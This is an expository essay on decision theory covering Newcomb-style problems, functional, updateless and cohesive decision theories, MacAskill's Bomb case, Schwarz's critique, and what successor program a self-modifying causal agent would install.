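If the predictor had simply forecast how many boxes she would take, she could make the forecast wrong every time by resolving to take both when she saw the million and only one when she didn't. Meacham avoids this problem by barring such agents from the game. Drescher's rule avoids it because the rule depends only on what she would do if she saw the million.

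Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same problem. The driver gives him a benefit worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that he will give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet some philosophers think that he should pay but that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these verdicts differ because of how the stories are told, and they put little faith in intuitions that depend on the telling.

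### The rules

Meacham's cohesive decision theory assigns a value to each comprehensive strategy S, which specifies an act for every decision problem:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here ic stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief, iu for her initial utilities, and w for the ways the world might be. She should find a strategy with the highest value and perform the act it assigns to her present situation. The strategy can assign different acts to different situations, so what she has learned still affects what she does, but it doesn't affect how she ranks the strategies.

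The view that an agent should honour commitments she would have made has an evidential and a causal version, like standard decision theory. Under the evidential version, she should leave the $1,000 behind, because learning at the outset that she would follow that strategy would have been excellent news. Under the causal version, she should leave it behind only if following the strategy would influence the prediction. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, following the strategy would not influence it, so she should take both boxes.

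Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, presented in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), has a similar effect. An updateless agent doesn't revise its original probabilities when it observes something. It chooses the response to that observation that would have the best results on average, judged by those original probabilities. When it sees the million, it therefore still gives weight to the possibility of an empty box, and it takes one box.

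In Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition. In Newcomb's problem, a disposition to leave the $1,000 behind leads the predictor to fill the other box, so one-boxing is rational on this theory. This is close to Gauthier's early view, on which acts that express a rational disposition are rational.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is easiest to compare with CDT. If x is what the agent has observed and V is the value of the outcome, the two rules are

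CDT: choose the act a that maximises E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]

FDT: choose the act a that maximises E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]

The term "do" marks an intervention, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. A causal agent supposes that her body performs a different act. An FDT agent supposes that her decision function gives a different output for the input x, and that everything that depends on this output differs too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. They illustrate it with two accurate calculators on opposite sides of the world, which show the same answer to a sum although neither affects the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*) defends the theory.

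Both rules include the observation x. The causal agent treats it as evidence about the world, while the FDT agent uses it only to determine which output of her function she is choosing. When she sees the million, she reasons that if her function's response to a full box were to take both boxes, the predictor would probably not have put the million in, and she could expect $11,000. If the response were to take one box, she could expect $990,010, so she takes one.

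### Changing the rule in two places

MacDermott and colleagues use graphs to show what distinguishes these theories from the standard ones. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. In the transparent problem, an arrow runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what the predictor has done. Arrows also run from both the prediction and the act to her winnings. A mechanised graph gives each of these variables a second one, which represents the rule that determines its value. For the act, this is the agent's decision rule, such as "take one box if the million is there, and otherwise take both". An arrow from her decision rule to the predictor's rule represents the predictor's knowledge of her.

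A causal agent could depart from CDT by evaluating decision rules instead of acts, or by no longer conditioning on what she has seen. Each cell in the table gives her expected payoff first for leaving the $1,000 behind and then for taking both boxes, where p is her probability, before looking, that the box is full.

| | She conditions on seeing the million | She doesn't condition on it |
|---|---|---|
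| She selects an act | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | p × $1,000,000 or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| She selects a decision rule | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $990,010 or $11,000 |

If the agent selects an act, she treats it as separate from the rule that the predictor examined, so the prediction stays the same and the act affects only the $1,000. If she selects a rule but takes the full box as given, the rule can't affect the prediction either. Leaving the $1,000 behind looks better only if she selects a rule and also stops taking the full box as given. MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because the latter describes only the first of these changes.

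These two changes are enough to produce one-boxing with transparent boxes, even if the agent has an ordinary view of causation. FDT's unusual notion of dependence matters in other cases, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with identical source code. MacDermott and colleagues classify six theories by their verdicts:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
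|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends defecting because changing the rule in one machine has no physical effect on the other. Under FDT, the agent chooses what the shared code does wherever it runs.

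This notion of dependence makes FDT harder to apply. We can discover causes by experiment, such as by randomly assigning acts to people. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would discover what depends on its decision function. An agent using updateless evidential decision theory (EDT) needs to know only correlations. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to diverge only in problems like the smoking lesion, which many philosophers consider poorly defined.

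### Commitment without a device

A causal agent who wants to bind herself has to hear about the problem early, find a commitment device and often pay for it, as the agent who signed the $300,000 contract did. An agent who follows an updateless theory gets the benefits of the ideal commitment without doing any of this. Meacham adds that, unlike the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, cohesive decision theory doesn't require her to have made a plan or to have any willpower. It specifies which act she should perform, as standard decision theory does.

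An FDT agent also has no reason to avoid information, because she will act on the best policy whatever she sees. An evidential agent does better if she doesn't look, so she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold if the predictor then forecast her blindfolded choice. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rationality could make ignorance worth so much.

These advantages depend on what the agent is like when the predictor examines her. If a lifelong causal decision theorist converts to FDT after the examination, and the predictor didn't foresee it, she will almost certainly find the box empty.

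Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to predictably behave as though one had. A causal theorist can reply that only the precommitment influences the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their argument gets its force from the further claim that FDT agents get more utility.

An agent can follow FDT and still end up badly off, as they illustrate with a variant of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case. Here giving in costs the agent $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. The blackmailer again acts only if she predicts payment, but she wrongly predicts it with probability 0.0009. A policy of paying costs $1,000 every time. A policy of refusing costs

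0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

on average, so under FDT the agent should refuse. She should refuse even after the demand has arrived, when she can work out that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her a million. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, she should pay.

### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case called Bomb, in which this kind of loss is much worse. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* gives a tidier version, in which the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. She sees a live bomb in the left box and will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. If she takes the right box, her living room will be covered in glitter that will take her hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that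 she would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left. Its predictions of this kind are wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

Under FDT, she should take the left box. If that is her policy, the left box will contain a bomb only when the predictor has made a mistake, so she has one chance in 10²⁴ of burning to death and otherwise has nothing to clean up. If her policy is to take the right box, she will almost certainly have to clean up the glitter. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as a few hours of cleaning.

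In Drescher's problem, an FDT agent who sees two full boxes gives up $1,000 but still gets a million, whereas one who sees the bomb knows that she has already missed the benefit of her policy and that following it now will kill her. MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls guaranteed payoffs. Roughly, an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring her should choose the best one.

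*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tries to answer this charge, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* attributes such objections to a failure to take subjunctive dependence seriously. Defenders of FDT can accept MacAskill's principle for an agent who is certain of the outcomes from the start, but the agent in Bomb becomes certain only after she looks. Someone who thinks she should save her life will reply that she has already looked, and so is certain, by the time she chooses.

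Another reply is that, if the predictor worked by simulating her, she might be the simulation, whose choice decides whether the real person faces a bomb. But this supports taking the left box only if she already expects to take it. In that case the real person would almost never see a bomb, so anyone who does see one is almost certainly the simulation and can safely take the left box. If she expects to take the right box, both the simulation and the real person see a bomb. She then has about an even chance of being real, and so of burning to death if she takes the left box, which is far too great a risk to save somebody a few hours of cleaning. So causal reasoning supports whichever policy she expects to follow, as in Dorothea's game with her twin.

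Some defenders answer that for any decision theory we can invent a problem that punishes its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such problems by claiming only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. But Bomb seems fair by this standard, because the predictor responded to what the agent would do, not to her theory. Defenders therefore have to say that FDT does well in Bomb, since nearly everyone who follows it there avoids the cleaning, and accept what happens to the unlucky one.

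In real life, anyone in this position should suspect that the story about the predictor is false, because hardly anything is as certain as the predictor's accuracy is supposed to be. She might also doubt FDT. A commenter on the *Reframing* post suggested that she should take the right box, since nobody can be very confident of any decision theory and she would lose only an afternoon by wrongly rejecting FDT, but would burn to death by wrongly following it. This is sensible advice, though it doesn't help someone who is sure of FDT.

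### Schwarz's critique

In his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz objects to a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that he had refereed for a philosophy journal. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, and who knows that she will never be in such a situation again. He thinks she would be insane not to pay. If she were the kind of person who refuses, she probably wouldn't have been blackmailed, but it is too late for her to avoid that now. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

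Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who see two full boxes, CDT agents leave with $1,001,000 and FDT agents with $1,000,000. Among everybody who enters the room, CDT agents average $11,000 and FDT agents $990,010. The agents face the same choice in the first comparison, while in the second, FDT agents also get credit for being offered better choices. When a reader pressed him, Schwarz said he preferred to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the problems came about, but that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

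In the Procreation case, FDT agents don't seem to get better options. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT, he should have children. A causal theorist in his position would have none and be happier.

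A reader objected that the case is impossible if each son is certain to choose as his father did, because the man's existence would then rule out one of his options. Schwarz replied that he had meant the choices would only probably match, and that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents did better. A defender of FDT could argue that people who are never born lose something, but that is a controversial basis for a decision theory. She could instead call the problem unfair because the man's existence depends on his father's choice, but cooperation between twins also depends on what someone else does with the same decision function.

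Schwarz also objects that an FDT agent has to suppose something impossible when she considers the alternative to her actual choice. If her function returns "one box", it does so by mathematical necessity, so it could not have returned "both boxes". When mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime number, they derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if the function returned "both boxes", the predictor would have both left the box empty and filled it.

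Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the lack of a theory of such suppositions is FDT's main drawback. They reply that mathematicians can reason quite well about an unproved conjecture and its negation, although one of the two must be impossible. An FDT agent also needs to answer only the narrow question of how a predictor's forecast would differ if the function's output were different. Schwarz doesn't see why the agent has to suppose anything impossible. She could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which might easily be true or false. This would bring FDT closer to Fisher's theory.

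Schwarz agrees that the choices he calls irrational have an apparent advantage, and that situations like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma have come up often in human evolution. But he thinks an agent can get much of that advantage by caring about different things. A causal agent too proud to submit to blackmail will refuse to pay, and few people will try to blackmail her. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each twin gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. For a twin who minds the other's years in prison as much as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing, and it is much better if the other stays silent too. She would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks choices like that practically never arise.

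### Which earlier self?

The figure of $990,010 is calculated from the agent's point of view at the moment it would have made the commitment, when it knew about the predictor, its accuracy and its rule for filling the boxes, but hadn't yet seen what was in them. The theories' formulas don't single out this moment. In FDT's formula, the description of the problem belongs to P and G, and the sight of the million is x. If P already included that observation, FDT would recommend taking both boxes.

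Meacham considers three ways to interpret the agent's "initial beliefs" in cohesive decision theory. They could be the first beliefs she ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to give these special authority. If she had been born knowing what was in the boxes, the strategy that looked best by her first beliefs would be to take both. He prefers to use her "ur-priors", the degrees of belief she ought to have if she had no evidence. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a third possibility to him, which is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.

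Ur-priors avoid the arbitrariness, but they make the theory much harder to apply. Someone with no evidence doesn't know that she will meet a predictor who rewards one-boxing. She has to consider every kind of being she might meet, including demons who punish it, as in Newcomb's Revenge. Her best strategy can still specify what to do once she has learned about a particular predictor, but its value depends on how likely she thought each being was before she knew anything. Some philosophers believe only one set of ur-priors is rational. If they are wrong, two people with the same evidence and aims could have different commitments to honour.

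*Reframing* makes a related point in a reply to a comment. An agent who gave up everything it had learned wouldn't even know what kind of universe it was in, so people who reason this way usually keep some of their knowledge, and they need a reason for keeping that part. The post mentions an attempt by Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) to let an agent use more of what it has learned, so that it isn't stuck with the commitments of a poorly informed earlier self, but expresses doubt that the attempt works.

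An earlier self may also have wanted different things, as the woman at dinner did. The formula above uses her initial utilities, so she should stop after one glass if she started out with her noon preferences. Meacham also gives a version that keeps her initial beliefs but uses her current utilities. Under this version, she should decide at noon to go out, because the best strategy by her noon preferences is to go and have one glass. At nine she should keep drinking, provided that by then she would rather be out than at home, so she ends up with the same outcome as the myopic chooser.

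Even an agent who follows the first version at noon might not follow it at nine. Meacham concedes that, under his theories, an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys even though she expects to give in and drink there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home because she expects to drink if she goes.

Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should care what seemed reasonable by her initial beliefs when she now knows better. He answers that the objection begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs. If the objectors want a reason to accept cohesive decision theory, he points out that it gives intuitively correct verdicts on cases. But he lists one-boxing with transparent boxes among its counterintuitive consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares, who trust such intuitions less, rely on the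 utility that FDT agents achieve. To calculate it, they have to specify the point in time from which they are averaging, and in cases like Bomb the answer depends on which point they choose.

### Theories of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* offers a way to keep most of that theory's practical advice without claiming that it is rational to burn to death. It proposes that everybody should make a "great commitment", as early as possible, to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has done this will pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and take the box with the bomb, but she can agree with a causal theorist that each of these acts is irrational when the time comes. On this view, FDT, updateless decision theory and their relatives are attempts to work out what the great commitment covers.

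The post goes too far in calling it tautologically good to make this commitment, because a general commitment can also do harm, for instance if the agent meets Schwarz's demon. It can also be unclear what the commitment requires when several people have made it. One reader wondered whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 in every game in which two players must agree on how to divide $10. If the other player has done the same, neither will get anything, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed in the mail.

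It is also unclear whether anyone can make such a commitment just by deciding to. Kavka's man couldn't form an intention that he expected to have no reason to carry out. The post compares making the great commitment to telling oneself at night to get up early. It describes the commitment as a psychological change that leaves a person feeling loyal to her past self and unable to bear betraying it. Such a person might well pay the driver. But if she cares about this loyalty for its own sake, paying gets her something she wants, and she may be one of Schwarz's causal agents with unusual preferences. Her loyalty would have to be extraordinarily strong to make her take the box with the bomb.

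The proposal also gives up the main advantage of the updateless theories, which is that the agent doesn't need an early opportunity to commit herself. Someone who has made the great commitment can apply it to problems she never foresaw, but she must have made it at some point. A person who first thinks about the problem with two full boxes in front of her hasn't made any commitment. On this account she has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so the answer to whether she should honour a commitment she never made would be no.

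Dai objected in the comments that the proposal concedes too much. He cares more about what "rational" means than about making the recommendations easier to accept. Until someone rules out a theory on which people should simply do what is rational at all times, he doesn't want to concede that they should force their future selves to be irrational. The post's author replied that commitment could count as a second part of rationality, which earlier theorists had overlooked. But for a person looking at the bomb, taking the left box would still be rational in one sense and taking the right box in the other, and she would need a further reason to choose between them. The author doesn't fully believe in the proposal, and expects that anyone who tries to justify taking the left box as the correct decision will have to defend a position on what is real, such as whether the person looking at the bomb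 exists.

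## What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

An agent that can edit its own program can replace the procedure that produces its acts, so it doesn't have to hope that a resolution will hold. Under CDT, self-modification is an act like any other, and the agent should install whichever successor would have the best expected effects. If nobody is predicting the agent, that will usually be a causal agent much like itself, but it may be a stranger one if somebody is.

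### Choosing a successor at 7 a.m.

Suppose a CDT agent values money in proportion to its amount and can rewrite its own program at 7 a.m. That afternoon it will face two Newcomb problems, each with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. One predictor made her forecast at 6 a.m. by reading the old program, and the other will make his at 8 a.m. by reading the new one.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains that a CDT agent evaluates an act by holding fixed everything that happened before it. Here the act is the rewriting at 7 a.m., so everything before then stays fixed.

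The predictor makes its 8 a.m. forecast after the agent rewrites itself, and the forecast depends on the rewrite. Installing a one-boxing successor will probably cause the predictor to put in the million, so the successor can expect $990,000 instead of $11,000, just as an agent that binds itself before the prediction can.

The 6 a.m. predictor has already filled her boxes. By the usual causal argument, a successor that takes both boxes will get $1,000 more than one that takes only the opaque box, whatever that box contains. The agent should therefore install a successor that takes one box from the 8 a.m. predictor and both boxes from the 6 a.m. predictor. This successor is usually called Son-of-CDT.

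The agent won't install FDT, even though it knows that FDT agents who meet the 6 a.m. predictor end up with far more money. At 7 a.m. it can't change what the predictor read an hour earlier, so it expects that an FDT successor would find the same contents in the opaque box and give up $1,000. A good predictor will have worked out at 6 a.m. what the old program was going to turn into, and will have left the box empty.

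When the forecast is made matters only because it affects whether the rewriting can influence it. A third predictor might make her forecast at noon, but from a copy of the program taken at 6 a.m. The successor should take both of her boxes, because the rewriting at 7 a.m. does not affect her forecast. If she were going to check the new program before filling the boxes, the successor should take only one.

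Son-of-CDT may not know which program a predictor has read. If q is the probability, judged at 7 a.m., that it was the new one, one-boxing is the better policy when

q × $979,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which means q > 1/980. Son-of-CDT will therefore one-box unless it is almost certain that the forecast came from the old program.

The successor also differs from an ordinary causal agent in how it treats new information. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that rewrites itself at time t to do, from then on, whatever would have been best by its causal calculations at t, which makes it updateless about anything it learns later. If a predictor reads the new program and fills two transparent boxes, the successor will leave the $1,000 behind even when it sees the million. If Omega reads the new program, tosses a coin and asks for $100 on tails, the successor will pay. But it still acts on what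 the agent knew when it rewrote itself at 7 a.m. If the agent already knew then that the coin had landed tails, it had nothing to gain from installing a successor that pays, so its successor will refuse.

A causal agent could reach a different answer about the 6 a.m. forecast if the predictor had simulated the agent's whole morning. The agent might then suspect that it was in the simulation and install a one-boxer to cause the million to be there, as in the cases that Cooper and colleagues study. This wouldn't help against a predictor who relied on general facts about such programs instead of a simulation.

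### Imitating a timeless agent

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, treats an agent's decision as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that a causal or evidential agent able to modify itself will choose, "on a large class of problems", to imitate a timeless agent rather than stay as it is.

He imagines people who have evolved a capacity for sticking to diets, so that once they make a resolution they carry it out without reconsidering. A causal agent with this capacity should resolve to take one box before the predictor examines her. Yudkowsky then compares this with a version of the smoking lesion in which 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10 per cent of people who don't. Chewing gum in fact protects them, but a gene that causes abscesses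 also makes people chew:

| | Deaths among people who chew gum | Deaths among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Without the gene | 8% | 11% |

A causal agent who knows that somebody will offer her gum has no reason to resolve to refuse it, because her resolution wouldn't remove the gene. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper said that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as cases like this. Yudkowsky disagrees, because even a causal agent would bind herself in Newcomb's problem but not in the gum case.

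That difference disappears when the forecast comes before the agent can bind itself. At 7 a.m., a causal agent can't influence a forecast made at 6 a.m., just as it can't influence a gene. It therefore has no more reason to become a one-boxer for that problem than to give up gum. It would imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems, but not on those where rewriting itself can't influence the forecast.

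If the agent could only stay as it was or become timeless in every respect, becoming timeless would gain it $979,000 for each forecast based on the new program and lose it $1,000 for each forecast based on the old one. It should therefore convert unless it expects at least 979 forecasts based on the old program for every one based on the new. If it can write any program it likes, it prefers Son-of-CDT to both options.

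Nate Soares puts the same limit on self-modification in *notes on can you control the past*, his comments on an essay by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith suggests that Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city, could reason that if he doesn't pay, the driver must have been unreliable at predicting him, so he can safely keep the money. Soares replies that some theories do work like this, but agents who follow them expect to die in the desert in any future case of this kind. These agents would pay in advance to become agents who pay the driver, provided the driver makes the prediction after the modification.

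Soares doesn't accept this limit for himself. In his view, a predictor who reasons accurately about someone's decision algorithm is running that algorithm. He imagines a predictor called Omicron, who can't foresee what he will draw on a whiteboard but can easily work out whether he will one-box, because that requires copying only the small part of his mind that settles simple choices. He thinks his decision procedure controls whatever comes after each of its instances, including the one in Omicron's reasoning, though he denies that he personally controls the past. On this view, the 6 a.m. forecast does depend on the algorithm that chooses a successor at 7 a.m., but a causal agent ignores that dependence because it counts only what follows from its own physical act.

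### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which this restriction costs a causal agent $100 million. It alters their earlier story about the researcher with a computer virus, and they call it the Retro Blackmail problem. The events happen in this order:

1. A researcher obtains the original program of a wealthy artificial agent.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, may install a patch that would make it refuse all demands of this kind.
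3. The researcher, who hasn't seen whether the agent installed the patch, predicts from the original program whether it did and whether it will pay.
4. If he is confident that it will pay, he releases the virus and demands $100 million. If it refuses, the virus costs each of them $150 million.

At step 2, the agent's losses are as follows:

| | Researcher will predict the patch | Researcher will predict no patch |
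|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | $0 | $150 million |
| Don't install it | $0 | $100 million |

The researcher's prediction depends on the original program, which the agent can't change. If he predicts the patch, he won't release the virus, and the patch makes no difference. If he predicts no patch, he will release the virus, and a patched agent, which has to refuse to pay, will lose an extra $50 million. Under CDT, the agent should therefore not install the patch. The researcher can follow this reasoning, so he releases the virus and collects $100 million.

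Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if a causal agent were certain that the researcher would predict no patch, it would even pay $49 million to stop somebody else from installing one, because the patch would cost it the extra $50 million.

Acting sooner wouldn't have helped the agent. The researcher bases his prediction on the program the agent started with, so even a patch installed a year before the theft wouldn't affect it. A causal agent that considers the danger at any time after its creation will reach the same conclusion. But it would gladly pay for the patch if it faced a blackmailer who reads its current program.

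Soares and Fallenstein want a theory under which the agent instead reasons that the program the researcher examines will face the same choice about the patch and decide it the same way. If the agent installs the patch, the researcher will have predicted this and there will be no virus. If it doesn't, he will have predicted that too, and the agent will lose $100 million. The agent should therefore install the patch.

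Here too, a causal agent might suspect that it is the researcher's simulation. Suppose it expects not to install the patch and cares about the real agent's money. Installing the patch saves $100 million if the agent is the simulation and loses $50 million if it is real, so the agent should install it if it thinks the chance of being the simulation is above one in three. But a researcher can also predict what a program will do without running it, by proving things about it.

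### Evidential and updateless agents

An evidential agent would install the patch, because doing so is good evidence that the researcher predicted it. It would also keep its policy of one-boxing with an opaque box, even if the predictor made the forecast before the agent could rewrite itself, because turning itself into a two-boxer would be evidence that the box is empty.

With transparent boxes, however, Meacham shows that EDT can fail to recommend itself. Before it looks, an evidential agent expects to do much better if it follows a rule of taking one box whatever it sees. EDT isn't such a rule, so the agent should replace EDT for this problem. If it has already seen the million when it gets the chance to rewrite itself, it won't replace EDT. An evidential agent's successor is limited by what the agent already knew when it rewrote itself, while Son-of-CDT is also limited by what the rewriting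 could influence.

Another case from Soares and Fallenstein, the Evidential Blackmail problem, shows how much an evidential agent can gain from changing. An agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there will be one, and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million if he asked. If there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't, he sends a message that asks for the money and explains all this.

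An evidential agent that receives the message pays. Given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent scandals. Before any message arrives, a policy of paying has an expected cost of

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

while a policy of refusing costs only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. An evidential agent that thinks about this in time should turn itself into one that refuses. A causal agent would refuse anyway.

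An FDT agent would keep itself in all of these cases. It already follows the policy that looks best before it observes anything, and it already treats a predictor's model of its decision function as depending on that function. No successor could improve on this just by acting differently. The verdicts compare as follows, assuming that the agent can rewrite itself before it sees the boxes, the virus or the message:

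| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, forecast from the new program | Replaces itself | Keeps itself | Keeps itself |
| Opaque box, forecast from the old program | Keeps itself | Keeps itself | Keeps itself |
| Transparent boxes, forecast from the new program | Replaces itself | Replaces itself | Keeps itself |
| Retro Blackmail | Keeps itself | Replaces itself | Keeps itself |
| Evidential Blackmail | Keeps itself | Replaces itself | Keeps itself |

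Soares and Fallenstein point out that even an updateless agent will pay the researcher in Retro Blackmail if it compares policies by their physical effects. Such an agent would also see no reason to change its decision procedure.

### Does a theory fail if its followers would replace it?

Yudkowsky and Soares hold in *Functional Decision Theory* that we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They accept that a theory that implies its followers should abandon it as soon as possible may deserve credit for exposing its own flaws, but they don't think it can be correct. If it were, people might have reason to keep their loved ones from learning the correct theory, because learning it could make them do worse.

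Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. Soares and Fallenstein give a simple example. At time 1, a causal agent can rewrite itself. At time 2, someone copies it. At time 3, each copy can rewrite itself, and at time 4 the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. At time 1, the agent should turn itself into a cooperator, because the copy will then cooperate too. If it misses that chance, neither copy should change at time 3, because each will do better by defecting, whatever the other does.

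The agent wants the same thing at times 1 and 3, and learns nothing surprising in between. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. The causal agent's target changes although its preferences don't, and at time 1 it should pay to prevent this. A causal theorist can answer that the agent's power has changed, because at time 1 one act determines what two players will do, whereas at time 3 each act determines what only one of them will do. This is a reasonable explanation of why the theory's advice changes, but an agent who can foresee the change will still want to be rid of the theory.

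Meacham examines the general requirement, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1982). Skyrms observed that choosing a decision theory for a whole series of problems is itself a decision problem, to which we can apply the theory. In Meacham's version, a theory is self-recommending, given certain beliefs and utilities, if every comprehensive strategy that a follower of the theory might carry out is among those the theory ranks highest.

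No theory should have to pass this test for every agent. Suppose someone knows a coin landed heads, but also knows she will forget this before she bets on it. She may prefer always betting on heads to following EDT, but only because she expects to apply EDT with worse information. Similarly, someone who now cares about the happiness of all sentient beings, but expects to care only about money later, won't want her later self to pursue its own aims efficiently. Meacham therefore restricts the test to agents who expect to update their beliefs in the standard way and keep the same utilities, and who are almost certain they will follow the theory.

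Even under these restrictions, EDT fails in the transparent-box case and CDT fails in Satan's Apple. By causal standards, Eve would do much better following a rule that stops her after a hundred pieces. Meacham considers these failures a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another theory. Both theories would pass in these two cases if we tested only agents who can bind themselves, but he rejects that defense along with the Binding Principle.

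Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* sets out the two-boxers' reply that if powerful beings reward irrationality, it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything. Someone who could earn millions by believing that Paris is in Ohio might do well to acquire the belief, but it would still be false. A being could also pay people to give up FDT, and an FDT agent that knew about the offer should take it if the payment was large enough. A being could make the same kind of offer to followers of any theory, so if such offers refuted one theory, they would refute them all.

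This shows that the test needs limits, but it doesn't excuse every failure. Any theory would fail against a being that pays people to abandon it, whatever they do afterward. But the 8 a.m. predictor responds only to what the successor will do, and some theories have no trouble with him. In Satan's Apple, nobody predicts Eve's choices or rewards her for irrationality. She loses Eden only if she takes infinitely many pieces. A causal theorist who wants to excuse that failure has to argue instead that rationality applies to each choice separately.

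Passing the test also proves very little, because it shows only that a theory's followers would be satisfied with it by its own standard, and a bad standard may be easy to satisfy. A rule of always choosing the act with the lowest expected utility would pass in ordinary problems. Someone who used it to choose a successor would pick the one that would do worst, which would be another follower of the rule. CDT itself passes in Retro Blackmail, even though keeping it costs the agent $100 million, while an evidential agent avoids that loss by replacing itself.

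Failing it is more telling, but getting from "a causal agent should stop being one" to "CDT is false" still takes a premise connecting the best procedure to install with the rational act. Parfit and Gauthier disagree about a connection of this kind. Without that premise, a causal theorist can say that CDT is right about which acts are rational, including the act of getting rid of CDT.

Soares's main objection doesn't depend on stability either, though he counts instability and weakness against blackmail as drawbacks of theories that keep the driver's money. He would split the hitchhiker's problem into two cases. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the driver reasons correctly about the hitchhiker, and that otherwise she guesses at random, which makes her right 97.5 per cent of the time overall. If she guessed, everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should keep the money. If she reasoned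 correctly, Soares thinks it makes no sense for the hitchhiker to imagine being in the city and not paying, because accurate drivers leave people in the desert if they wouldn't pay. Soares believes he has a proof that anyone who disagrees with his theory must disagree about the case of the perfect predictor, though he hasn't had a computer check it. Carlsmith doubts that we can always split up a predictor's accuracy like this. Even if we can, a causal theorist will say that the hitchhiker should hold his location fixed when he imagines not paying. Comparing successors can't settle this dispute about what would happen if he acted differently, because each side will use its own answer when it makes the comparison.

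### Several stable end points

Agents that start with different decision theories may not end up alike, even if each keeps rewriting itself to remove its faults, because an agent can remove only what it counts as a fault. Soares and Fallenstein argue that intelligent agents have reasons to get better at hitting their current optimization target, but won't by default exchange it for another.

At 9 a.m., Son-of-CDT may consider rewriting itself again. It judges each possible successor by the causal reckoning of 7 a.m., and by that standard its current program is already the best available. An FDT agent also has no reason to change. The two behave alike towards anyone who reads their current programs, but if each meets a predictor who read its program at 6 a.m., Son-of-CDT can expect $11,000 and the FDT agent $990,000. More reflection won't remove this difference, because Son-of-CDT can see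 that FDT agents get more money from this predictor and still conclude that each of them gave up $1,000.

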